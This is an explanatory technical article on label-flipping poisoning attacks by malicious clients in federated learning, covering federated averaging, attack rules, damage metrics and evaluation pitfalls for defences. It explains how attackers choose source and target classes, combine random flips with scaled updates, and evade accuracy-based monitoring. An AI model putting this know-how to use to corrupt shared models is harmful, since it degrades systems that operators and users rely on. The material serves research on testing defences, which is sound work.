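# Label-flipping attacks by malicious clients in federated learning

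## How federated learning works and how false labels enter it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients. A client may be a phone or an organisation such as a hospital or a bank. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model back to a central server, which coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photographs and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to upload.

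The server doesn't have the clients' training data, so it cannot check the labels. A client can put false labels on some of its examples, train on them as instructed and send back the result. This attack, called label flipping, is the simplest way to poison a federated classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) and the usual baseline for testing defences.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, splits each round into five steps. First, the server selects a sample of eligible clients; a phone, for instance, may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, the selected clients download the current model parameters and a training program. Third, each client runs the program on its own data. The program is normally stochastic gradient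 descent, which takes a small batch of examples at a time, calculates how the model's error on them depends on each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Fourth, the server collects and aggregates the clients' results. Fifth, it applies the aggregate to the shared model, and the next round starts from the updated model.

What a client contributes is its update, the difference between the parameters after its local training and the parameters it received. The standard rule for combining updates is FedAvg (federated averaging), which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. If wₜ stands for the model parameters at the start of round t, the rule is

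wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where Δₖ is the update of client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total over the clients that took part in the round. One can equally average the clients' new parameters with the same weights. The result is identical, because every client started from wₜ.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and a round with three clients.

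| Client | Examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 2.2 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.06 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.04, so the new parameter is 2.04. If false labels lower client C's update by 0.4, from −0.1 to −0.5, the new parameter becomes 1.80. The same reduction in client A's update, from +0.4 to 0, gives 2.00. A malicious client's influence on the model therefore grows with the size of its dataset, which is why Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that simply capping the size of each client's dataset is a highly effective defence against corrupted data.

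In practice, clients take many gradient steps between exchanges with the server, and how well this works depends on how similar their data are. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's dataset is a random draw from one common distribution, and non-IID when the distribution differs between clients. McMahan and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, by giving 100 clients 600 images each. They shuffled the images before dividing them in the IID version, while most clients in the non-IID version held only two of the ten digits. With one gradient step per client per round, a small convolutional network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID data. With five passes over the local data in batches of ten, it needed 20. On the non-IID data, the same change reduced the number of rounds only from 483 to 229.

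Avent and colleagues remark that the IID assumption almost never holds in practice. One failure they list is that two honest clients may label the same input differently because of personal preference or regional habit. A server that tries to detect label flipping by looking for clients with odd labels will therefore find some honest ones.

### Phones and organisations

Federations come in two main kinds. In a cross-device federation, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Most devices help train a given model at most once, and the server does not track them by identity. The best-known example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a live test on part of Gboard's user population,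 in which a new English language model for auto-correction, word completion and next-word prediction took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor.

A cross-silo federation joins two to about a hundred organisations that cannot or will not pool their records. The organisations are identifiable, have stable connections, and usually all take part in every round. Working deployments of this kind are harder to point to. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention WeBank, a Chinese bank that uses federated learning to predict credit risk. Avent and colleagues list reinsurance, drug discovery and health records among the fields for which people have proposed or described cross-silo applications.

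Researchers disagree about how much a malicious client matters in each kind of federation. Avent and colleagues expect that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among millions of phones but have enormous impact in a cross-silo federation. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) downplays the cross-silo danger because organisations are less likely than phones to fall under an attacker's control. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that corrupted data had no effect on cross-silo training, even under plain averaging. But they studied attacks on overall accuracy. An attack on a single class can seriously harm that class while barely changing overall accuracy, so their result does not rule out Avent and colleagues' concern for the attack described next.

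### Flipping a label

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, defined the attack in the form that most later work uses. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, and every malicious client changes the label of all its source-class examples to the target class. Their running example uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the malicious clients relabel airplanes as birds without changing the pixels. By default, the 50,000 training images are spread at random over 50 clients, so each client has 1,000 images, about 100 of them airplanes. Five malicious clients therefore mislabel about 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. The malicious fraction (the share of all clients that flip labels) is 10%. The flipped share (the share of all airplane images that carry the false label) is also about 10%,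 but only because the images were split randomly and evenly.

A false label affects training through the loss. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class. The derivative of this loss with respect to a class's raw score is p − 1 for the labelled class and p for every other class, where p is the model's current probability for that class. If a ten-class model gives an airplane image a probability of 0.7 for airplane and 0.1 for bird, the derivatives under the true label are −0.3 for airplane and +0.1 for bird. Training moves against the derivative, so the airplane score rises a little and the bird score falls a little. Under the label "bird", the derivatives are +0.7 for airplane and −0.9 for bird, so the airplane score falls and the bird score rises, both by much more. The derivatives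 for the other eight classes do not change. The better the model already recognises airplanes, the larger the change a false label causes.

Each malicious client trains on its falsely labelled data as instructed, with the prescribed loss, learning rate and number of passes, and sends the resulting update. The server receives parameter changes but no images, so it cannot use methods from centralised machine learning that filter out suspicious training examples, as Tolpegin and colleagues point out. Some cross-device systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Avent and colleagues raise the possibility of hardware attestation, in which a phone would certify that it computed its update correctly from pictures taken with its own camera. This would do little against label flipping, because the malicious client already computes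 its update correctly and the camera cannot verify the label that somebody gives a picture.

All this assumes that the server is honest. Tolpegin and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and nearly all work on the subject shares it, because anyone who controls the server can alter the model directly and does not need false labels.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a client's training data but does not change the training procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and writes the update directly. Every data poisoning attack produces an altered update, so it counts as a special case of model poisoning. The converse is doubtful, because an update produced by real training cannot take arbitrary values. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of max(x, y), whose derivative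 with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that derivative 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update. The cross-entropy example above is limited in a similar way, since the derivative with respect to a score always lies between −1 and 1.

In experiments on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters sorted by writer, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients used data poisoning, and from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% used model poisoning.

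Theoretical results are more mixed. In 2019 Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but knew of no formal statement of this. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues then proved something close to the opposite for personalised federated learning, where each client ends up with its own model. Their paper, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), shows that under certain learning guarantees, data poisoning can reproduce any attack that works by sending arbitrary gradients. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves a related result, that the best guarantees achievable against Byzantine clients, which may send any numbers, are also the best achievable against data poisoners. However, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) derives tighter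 bounds for data poisoning than for Byzantine clients on a quantity that governs how well the model does on new data, because poisoned gradients are still constrained by the smoothness of the loss function.

These equivalence theorems concern the worst data an attacker could devise. An attacker who relabels airplanes as birds uses only a small part of that freedom, so the theorems do not show that label flipping is a strong attack. They are also a reason not to treat label flipping as representative of data poisoning in general.

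### Targeted and untargeted aims

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to lower overall accuracy, and flip rules that affect every class serve this aim. A targeted attack is designed to produce particular errors without affecting the model's other predictions, which makes it harder to notice. *GShield* (2025) describes a targeted attack in which clients relabel airplanes as birds, train for the usual number of passes and submit their updates. The intended result, after many rounds, is a shared model that classifies airplanes as birds without a marked loss of overall performance.

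Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms, while Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish between them. A backdoor affects only inputs with a particular property, such as a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image or the green color of a car. A label-flipping attack on airplanes targets all images of airplanes, and nobody needs to alter them at test time.

### Why label flipping became the baseline

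Label flipping appeals to attackers largely because it is easy. Tolpegin and colleagues note that a malicious client doesn't need to know the network's architecture, the loss function or the overall distribution of the data. They add that relabelling takes almost no time or energy, and that a non-expert can do it without changing the federated learning software. In some applications, the attacker may not even need to edit a file. McMahan and colleagues recommended federated learning for tasks where labels come from ordinary use. When the task is predicting the next word a person will type, for example, each word typed is the label for the words before it, so anyone can supply a false label by typing.

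Model poisoning is more expensive than label flipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs physical phones at about $25 each, must break into them, and needs skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker can inspect the model. Avent and colleagues treat access as the normal case because the server sends the model to its clients, while Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker on a production phone must first defeat the operating system's security. Label flipping works whether or not the attacker can inspect the model. It was also already familiar from centralised machine learning, and it is easy to reproduce because the attack code only changes some labels before training starts.

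Label flipping is a weaker attack than model poisoning, so a defence that stops it may not stop model poisoning. Avent and colleagues observe that a defence that stops the strongest model poisoning will also stop label flipping. But an update from real training on false labels looks more like an honest update than a crude forgery does, so a defence built to catch forgeries has to be tested separately against label flipping.

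### What a test has to settle

A useful test of label flipping has to establish how much damage the false labels do and under what conditions, and whether the server can find the clients responsible.

The measure of damage should match the attack's aim. If a test set has ten classes of equal size and a model's accuracy on airplanes falls from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy falls by only four percentage points, as long as its accuracy on the other classes does not change.

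Whether label flipping does any damage can depend on the set-up. Suppose that a share q of all airplane images is labelled "bird" and that the model cannot tell these images from the rest. Cross-entropy over the pooled data is then lowest when the model gives "bird" a probability of q for airplane images, so the model favours "bird" only once q exceeds one half. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports a similar result for federated fine-tuning, in which clients adjust only the last part of a network. The malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. The attack had almost no effect when half of all clients were malicious. When only 30% were malicious but they held 64.3% of the circle images, the model classed 12.6% of test circles as donuts after 50 rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues trained whole networks, sampling five of the 50 clients in each round, and found that the model became worse at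 recognising the source class at far smaller shares of malicious clients. The number of malicious clients alone therefore predicts the damage poorly, and a result from one set-up may not carry over to another.

Identifying malicious clients is a separate problem from limiting the damage they do. The server can judge clients only by their updates, and an honest client with unusual data can send an update that resembles an attack. For example, a client that photographs only birds will also push the bird score up. If a defence discards that client's update, the model loses real information about birds, so a test of the defence has to count the honest clients it rejects as well as the malicious ones it catches.

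## Measuring the damage

Researchers measure the damage by running the trained model on correctly labeled test examples and counting its predictions in a confusion matrix, which has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Let C(i, j) be the number of test examples of class i that the model classifies as class j, nᵢ the number of test examples of class i, N the total number of test examples, and s and t the source and target classes.

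The following matrix is an invented example with ten classes of 1,000 test images each. The clean model comes from training without malicious clients. The poisoned model comes from the same training, except that some clients relabelled airplanes as birds.

| True class | Classified as airplane | Classified as bird | Classified as one of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, clean model | 800 | 30 | 170 |
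| Airplane, poisoned model | 400 | 430 | 170 |
| Bird, both models | 30 | 800 | 170 |
| Other eight classes, both models | 200 | 200 | 7,600 (6,400 correct) |

The usual measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Σᵢ C(i, i) / N | 80% | 76% |
| Source-class recall | C(s, s) / nₛ | 80% | 40% |
| Target-class recall | C(t, t) / nₜ | 80% | 80% |
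| Attack success rate | C(s, t) / nₛ | 3% | 43% |
| Attack impact | clean accuracy − accuracy under attack | – | 4 points |

Source-class recall and attack success rate add up to less than 100% here because both models also mistake 17% of airplanes for something other than a bird. Both metrics are worth reporting, since recall reflects all errors on the source class, while the attack success rate counts only those that assign the attacker's target class. With only two classes, the attack success rate is always 100% minus the source-class recall, as in the film-review task of *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), where malicious clients relabel positive reviews as negative.

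Target-class recall can be misleading on its own. It counts only images of real birds, and a model that is biased towards answering "bird" gets more of those right. When Tolpegin and colleagues made 10% of clients malicious, source-class recall on CIFAR-10 fell by a little over 6 points for each of the three class pairs they tried, while target-class recall rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points. The attack harms the target class by lowering its precision, the share of images classified as birds that really are birds. In the invented example, precision drops from 800 out of 1,030 (77.7%) to 800 out of 1,430 (55.9%).

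### Overall accuracy and the size of the attack

Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set:

accuracy = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × recallᵢ

With K classes of equal size, a loss of D points in one class therefore lowers accuracy by D / K points. With 100 classes, the 40-point loss in the example would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so an operator who watches only accuracy could easily mistake the drop for noise. Tolpegin and colleagues likewise expect targeted attacks to be much harder to notice on datasets with 100 classes or more.

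When all ten clients in *Federated Art Chase* relabelled circles as donuts, the final model classified 97.8% of test circles as donuts. Its overall accuracy was still 87.92%, only 9.70 points below the run without an attack. That drop is close to the 9.78 points expected from misclassifying 97.8% of circles, which made up a tenth of the test set.

Overall accuracy can fall even less if recall on the target class rises. With 40% of clients relabelling dogs as cats, Tolpegin and colleagues found that dog recall fell by 69.2 points to 0%. That alone would have lowered accuracy by about 6.9 points, but it fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Cats that the model no longer mistook for dogs probably made up the difference. With 10% malicious clients, for which per-class figures are available, dog recall fell by 6.12 points and cat recall rose by 3.00, which together lowered accuracy by only about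 0.3 points.

When an attack flips one class into another, the main measures should be source-class recall and attack success rate, with accuracy as a check on whether the attack also disturbed other classes. When the flip rule changes every class, overall accuracy and attack impact are the natural choice because every class contributes to the loss. Shejwalkar and colleagues used attack impact for this reason in their study of untargeted attacks.

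When an attack relabels each class i as f(i), it can be worth reporting the attack success rate alongside overall accuracy. The rate can be extended to Σᵢ C(i, f(i)) / N, the share of all test examples that the model classifies as the attacker intended. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack of this kind on MNIST, in which 40% of clients swapped the labels of 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Under one of the existing defences they compared, accuracy averaged 0.36%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the model had almost certainly learned the swapped labels. A model with 10% accuracy could have learned nothing, yet overall accuracy alone would rank it above the swapped model, which has learned to tell the digits apart and only names them wrongly.

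### The background rate

A model that nobody has attacked also confuses some classes. Its attack success rate is the background rate, and only the increase above that rate is due to the attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models trained without malicious clients classified 16 airplanes as birds, 56 automobiles as trucks and 200 dogs as cats, out of 1,000 test images in each class. An attack success rate of 20% would therefore be a rise of 18.4 percentage points for airplanes classified as birds, but no rise for dogs classified as cats.

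In *Federated Art Chase*, the background rate for circles and donuts was 0.60%, or three of 500 test circles. The run with one malicious client out of ten also ended at 0.60%, so that attack had no measurable effect. When 30% of clients were malicious and the server used a defence, the rate was 0.80%, which is one more circle than the background. That difference is too small to tell whether the defence stopped the attack completely or let a little of it through.

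The clean run should match the poisoned one in everything except the false labels, including the division of the data among clients, the number of rounds and the random seed. The choice of aggregation rule is less obvious. If the server uses a defence, a clean run with the same defence isolates the effect of the attack, while a clean run with plain averaging also includes the accuracy lost to the defence itself. This choice can change the conclusion. Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for plain averaging with non-IID clients and 46.9% for Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. An attack could have almost no impact relative to Krum's clean run, and the model would still be far less accurate than an undefended one that had lost a few points to poisoning.

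### Which round, and how many runs

Federated training produces a new model every round, and the reported damage depends on which of them the researcher tests. When the server samples only a few clients per round, the number of malicious ones among them varies, so recall swings from round to round. Suppose a clean model has 80% source-class recall, and recall under attack alternates between 75% and 45% in the last rounds. The loss is 5 points in the best round, 35 points if training stops on a bad round, and 20 points on average.

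Published work uses all three kinds of figure. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy over all rounds with and without the attack. This favours the model's defenders, since the best round may be one in which few malicious clients took part, and an operator can find that round only with clean test data. *Federated Art Chase* reports the last round. With 30% of clients flipping labels, the attack success rate was still rising when training stopped, from 11.80% after 40 rounds to 12.60% after 50, so a longer run would probably have given a higher figure. In some experiments, Tolpegin and colleagues average recall over the last 125 of 200 rounds to smooth out the swings. Rahman and colleagues average accuracy over every round, including the early ones, when the model is poor even without an attack. Their defence had excluded all malicious clients by round 18 of 100 or 200, so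 the average also mixes models from before and after the exclusion. It is a fair summary of the whole training process, but the model people will use may be better than the average implies.

An average over late rounds is usually the safest single figure, provided its spread is reported too. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* measures spread with the coefficient of variation of source-class recall, which is the standard deviation over the rounds divided by the mean. In the example above, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so the coefficient is 0.25. A model with a steady recall of 60% would have a coefficient of 0. Although both models average 60%, only the steady one is a safe choice for an operator who has to stop at a particular round.

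Repeated runs also matter because the outcome can depend on which clients the researcher makes malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues choose them at random, repeat each experiment ten times by default and report the average. In their runs with 10% malicious clients, the standard deviation of the change in source-class recall was at most 1.45 points. That variation is small, but their clients hold equal random shares of the data, so any five clients have about the same number of airplane images. *Federated Art Chase* gives clients different data and runs each setting once, with its own draw of malicious clients. The 30% group did more damage than the 50% group because it happened to hold three times as many circle images. Drawing the clients again could reverse that order.

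The number of test images also limits precision. A recall of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points when measured on 1,000 images and 4 points when measured on 100, the number of test images per class in CIFAR-100. Repeating the training does not remove this error, because it affects every run alike.

### Whose test data

All of these measures need test labels that the attacker has not touched. In experiments this is easy, because researchers keep a central test set that no client holds. Such a set can still make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. *Federated Art Chase* starts from a model that the server has already trained, and that training included 403 of the 500 test circles. *Federated Art Chase* notes that these circles may be harder to flip than new ones, in which case the reported success rates are too low.

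In a real federation the server may have no labelled data, so the clients would have to test the model on their own examples, and malicious clients would score it against false labels. Suppose the clients in the invented example hold 1,000 airplanes and 1,000 birds for testing, and malicious clients have relabelled 100 of the airplanes as birds. The clean model classifies about three of those 100 as birds, so its measured bird recall is 803 out of 1,100, or 73.0%. The poisoned model classifies about 43 of them as birds and scores 76.6%, so the attack appears to improve bird recall. Recall on the remaining 900 airplanes would still fall from 80% to 40%, so an operator could find the damage by checking every class, as long as most of the source-class labels were correct.

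Outside an experiment, an operator also cannot measure attack impact directly. That would require comparing two training runs that differ only in whether the attack took place, and the operator has only one. The closest substitute is to track recall for each class from round to round and look for a class that falls while the others hold steady.

### What recent papers report

Few papers report enough of these measures to judge a one-class attack. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 attacks against 17 defences, and its table for data poisoning lists overall accuracy and attack success rate, each averaged over the defences. For label flipping on CIFAR-10, the average accuracy is 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without any attack, and the average success rate is 9.1%. If the whole loss of about 1.1 points came from one class in ten, that class would have lost 11 points of recall,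 but the table doesn't include source-class recall to confirm this. It also omits the background rate. Judging by Tolpegin and colleagues' counts, 9.1% would be a clear success for airplanes and birds but less than the normal error for dogs and cats. The averages also don't show whether a few defences failed badly or most failed a little.

Rahman and colleagues report overall accuracy, test error (the average loss on the test set) and the time the server needs to combine the updates. Accuracy is a sensible choice because their attack swaps all ten classes. But they give no results for training without an attack, so a reader cannot calculate the attack impact. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, their defence averages 70.09% accuracy, and two others average 70.13% and 70.28%. They don't estimate how much these figures vary between runs, so a reader cannot rank the three methods from these differences.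 They also don't report recall for individual classes, so a reader could not tell if a defence protected eight classes well and two badly.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) is more informative on a one-pair flip, since it gives accuracy, attack success rate and the background rate for the same test set. It omits source-class recall, but the success rate puts an upper limit on it. If the model classifies 12.6% of circles as donuts, it can recognise at most 87.4% of them. The paper reports a single run per setting, without confidence intervals. Some studies leave out one-class attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compares seven types of model by overall accuracy alone. It leaves for future work attacks that misclassify one class while preserving overall accuracy, so its results cannot be used to rank the models by how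 well they resist such attacks.

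## Which labels are flipped

The damage from false labels depends on which examples the malicious clients relabel and which labels they assign. The table lists the common flip rules. In the formulas, x is an example's input, y is its true label, and the K classes are numbered 0 to K − 1. The table's examples use the CIFAR-10 class numbers: airplane 0, automobile 1, bird 2, cat 3, deer 4, dog 5, frog 6, horse 7, ship 8, truck 9.

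| Rule | New label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | t if y = s, otherwise y | Airplanes become birds, and all other labels stay the same |
| Several pairs | f(y) for the chosen classes, otherwise y | Airplanes become birds and dogs become cats |
| Cyclic shift | (y + k) mod K | With k = 1, airplanes become automobiles and trucks become airplanes |
| Reversal | K − 1 − y | Airplanes become trucks and dogs become deer |
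| Random | A class drawn at random | One dog becomes a ship, the next a frog |
| Dynamic | The class c with the lowest p(c given x) under a surrogate model | A dog becomes a truck if the surrogate finds "truck" least likely for that photo |
| Partial | Any of the above with probability p, otherwise y | With p = 0.5, about half of the dogs become cats |

Papers usually write the reversal rule as C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes. The names of the rules vary more than the formulas, so the formula is a safer guide to which labels an attack flips. Tolpegin and colleagues call one-pair flipping a targeted attack, while *GShield* uses "semi-targeted" for attacks that turn one source class into one chosen class. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes the reversal rule as targeted even though it changes every label.

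### One source class and one target class

One-pair flipping suits an attacker who wants the model to make a particular mistake. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users in a large organisation who label spam as "non-spam" so that the shared filter lets it through.

Tolpegin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of class pairs, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided each dataset's training images at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained for one pass over their data, and the server averaged their models with equal weight. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers and reached 79.90% accuracy when trained centrally on all the data. A smaller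 network with two convolutional layers reached 91.75% on Fashion-MNIST. Each result is an average over ten runs.

For each dataset, the experiments used one class pair that the clean model often confused, one that it rarely confused, and one in between. The table gives the number of errors the clean model made on 1,000 test images of the source class, the percentage-point drop in source-class recall at three fractions of malicious clients, and the total change in recall over the other eight classes when 10% of clients were malicious.

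| Flip | Clean errors | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 6.28 | 48.3 | 70.5 | 0.34 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 6.22 | 36.3 | 54.7 | 0.16 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 6.12 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 0.17 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 2.23 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 0.01 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 9.96 | 28.7 | 58.9 | 0.09 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 8.87 | 19.9 | 43.4 | 0.20 |

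Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that a clean model's errors don't necessarily predict which label flip will do the most damage, and that an attacker may find it hard to pick the best pair. In their six comparisons on CIFAR-10, airplane → bird caused the largest loss in four and dog → cat in two, although the clean model already mistook a fifth of dogs for cats. On Fashion-MNIST, the most confused pair, shirt → T-shirt, wasn't the most vulnerable either.

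The airplane → bird flip looks more damaging than dog → cat partly because damage is measured in points of recall lost, and a class cannot lose more recall than it started with. When 40% of clients were malicious, dog recall fell from 69.2% to 0%. Airplane recall fell by 73 points in the same test, so the clean model must have recognised at least 73% of airplanes. As a share of the clean model's recall, the dog → cat flip did at least as much harm, because it eliminated all of the recall for dogs.

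The ranking at 10% is also unreliable. In the table, the three CIFAR-10 pairs are within 0.2 points of each other, but elsewhere in the same paper, the losses for what appears to be the same setting are 10.2 points for airplane → bird, 6.04 for automobile → truck and 7.92 for dog → cat. The two airplane figures differ by almost four points, nearly as much as the largest difference between pairs in either set. Clean errors are still a poor predictor, but these experiments don't show that rarely confused pairs are generally more vulnerable.

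### Why the damage stays within the pair

The total change in the other eight classes never exceeded 0.34 points. Gains and losses could cancel in this total, so per-class figures would be stronger evidence, but the way training works also suggests that the damage should be concentrated in the two classes involved in the flip.

Relabelling an airplane as a bird changes the derivatives of the loss only for the airplane and bird scores, as the earlier cross-entropy example showed. Each class has its own weight vector in the network's last layer, so the false label directly changes only the updates to the airplane and bird vectors there.

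The effect of a flipped label can spread through the earlier layers, which all classes share. Let h be the features that the last layer receives for an image, and w the weight vector for each class. The derivative of the loss with respect to h is Σ (p − label) w, summed over the classes, where "label" is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Changing the label from airplane to bird adds w(airplane) − w(bird) to this sum. Training moves against the derivative, so the false label pushes the features of airplane images in the direction w(bird) − w(airplane). A third class is affected only to the extent that its weight vector points in a similar direction.

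Correct labels limit how far the remaining damage spreads to other classes. With ten classes split evenly, a malicious client that relabels its 100 airplanes still trains on 900 correctly labelled images, and honest clients train on correct examples of every class. If changes in the shared layers make the model worse at recognizing ships, the loss on ships rises and training corrects the problem. Training cannot correct errors on airplanes in the same way, because some airplanes are mislabelled.

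### Why vulnerable pairs are hard to predict

Two effects work against each other. Suppose that a dog photo is so ambiguous that a perfectly trained clean model gives "dog" a probability of d and "cat" a probability of c. If malicious clients relabel a share q of all dogs as cats, the best-fitting probabilities become (1 − q)d for dog and c + qd for cat. "Cat" wins once

q > (1 − c/d) / 2

For a photo with d = 0.6 and c = 0.4, this happens when q exceeds about 17%. For an airplane that the model rates 95% airplane and 5% bird, q has to exceed about 47%. By this calculation, an attacker needs a smaller q when targeting two classes that the model already confuses.

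Federated training takes limited steps on the data of a few clients at a time, rather than fully fitting the pooled data. In a single step, the more certain the model is of the correct class, the more correct labels it takes to offset a false one. If the model gives an airplane photo 95% for "airplane", the derivative of the loss with respect to the airplane score is −0.05 for a correct label and +0.95 for a false one. One mislabelled airplane therefore pushes the score down as hard as 19 correctly labelled ones push it up. For a dog photo at 60%, the derivatives are −0.4 and +0.6, so only 1.5 correct labels are needed to offset a false one. The score of a class that the model knows well can therefore fall a lot in a round with many malicious clients, even when false labels are a small minority overall.

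Which effect dominates depends on the number of local steps, the learning rate and the clients the server samples, none of which appear in the clean model's confusion matrix. The balance can change abruptly. Flipping trouser labels to dress reduced trouser recall by 2.41 points when 20% of clients were malicious and by 40.3 points when 30% were. Anyone testing a defence should therefore include several pairs, with both high and low background rates, rather than look for a single worst pair.

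### Several pairs and whole-class permutations

A malicious client can flip several pairs of labels at once. Rahman and colleagues, for example, swapped 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on in MNIST, which flips all ten classes in five pairs. Ma, Zhao and Tian (2025), in *A defense method against multi-label poisoning attacks in federated learning*, tested flips of several labels on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the network-traffic datasets NSL-KDD and CICIDS-2017. They report that existing defences perform poorly against these attacks in particular. This is a little surprising, because a client that relabels more classes trains on fewer correct labels and should send a more unusual update. One possible reason is that some defences are designed to detect a single source and target class, and no single pair stands out when several are flipped.

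The reversal rule has become a standard baseline because it doesn't require choosing source and target classes. Shejwalkar and colleagues trace its use in federated learning to Fang, Cao and colleagues, who applied it in 2020.

When an attack replaces each label y with C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes, the class numbering determines which labels are swapped. On CIFAR-10, cats are labeled as frogs and automobiles as ships. On MNIST, 4 becomes 5 and 0 becomes 9. Renumbering the classes would change these pairs, so two papers that both use this formula may be testing attacks of quite different difficulty.

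With an odd number of classes, the rule leaves the middle class unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that Fang and colleagues use C − y in that case. With classes numbered from 0, this gives class 0 the label C, which doesn't exist. Treating that label as 0 leaves class 0 unflipped instead. A cyclic shift changes every label, which no rule that swaps classes in pairs can do when the number of classes is odd. The problem didn't arise in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments because their three datasets have even numbers of classes (62, 10 and 100).

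For unambiguous images, a label reversal or shift succeeds under the same condition as a flip between one pair of classes. The model misclassifies a class once more than half of that class's pooled labels are false. Reversals and shifts do broader damage because they affect every class.

### Random labels

Under random relabelling, a client gives a random subset of its examples random labels. The average update is less random than the labels, although *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) describes the updates as virtually random. Suppose the model gives an airplane photo 70% for "airplane", 10% for "bird" and 2.5% for each of the other eight classes. Averaged over all ten possible labels, the derivative of the loss is +0.6 for the airplane score, 0 for the bird score and −0.075 for each of the others. Random labels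 therefore push the model steadily towards equal probabilities for every class, which makes it less certain but doesn't teach it to mistake one particular class for another.

Random label flips are an inefficient way to change predictions. If a share q of airplane images carry false labels spread evenly over the nine other classes, each of those classes gets only q/9 of the labels. "Airplane" remains the most common label until q exceeds 90%, compared with 50% when all the false labels are "bird". Random relabelling is therefore an easier test of a defence than having the same number of malicious clients relabel one class as a single other class.

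*SpyShield*, a defence tested on Fashion-MNIST with 150 clients, was evaluated against both kinds of attack.

Its experiments use both random flips and cyclic shifts, so that they also cover structured false labels. The cyclic shifts replace an attack from an earlier study.

Attackers often combine random relabelling with scaling up their model updates. In the version described in *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience*, the malicious client multiplies its update by n/η, where n is the number of clients in the average and η is the server's learning rate. With ten clients and η = 1, the update grows tenfold, which cancels the division by ten in the average. Once the honest clients' updates are close to zero, the new shared model is approximately the attacker's own. This scaling is model poisoning, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of the false labels' effect.

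### Static and dynamic flipping

All the rules so far are static, meaning they choose the false label without using a model. Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed a dynamic alternative for untargeted attacks. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the shared model, on the unaltered data of the clients it controls. It then gives each example the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, so two dog photos can get different false labels.

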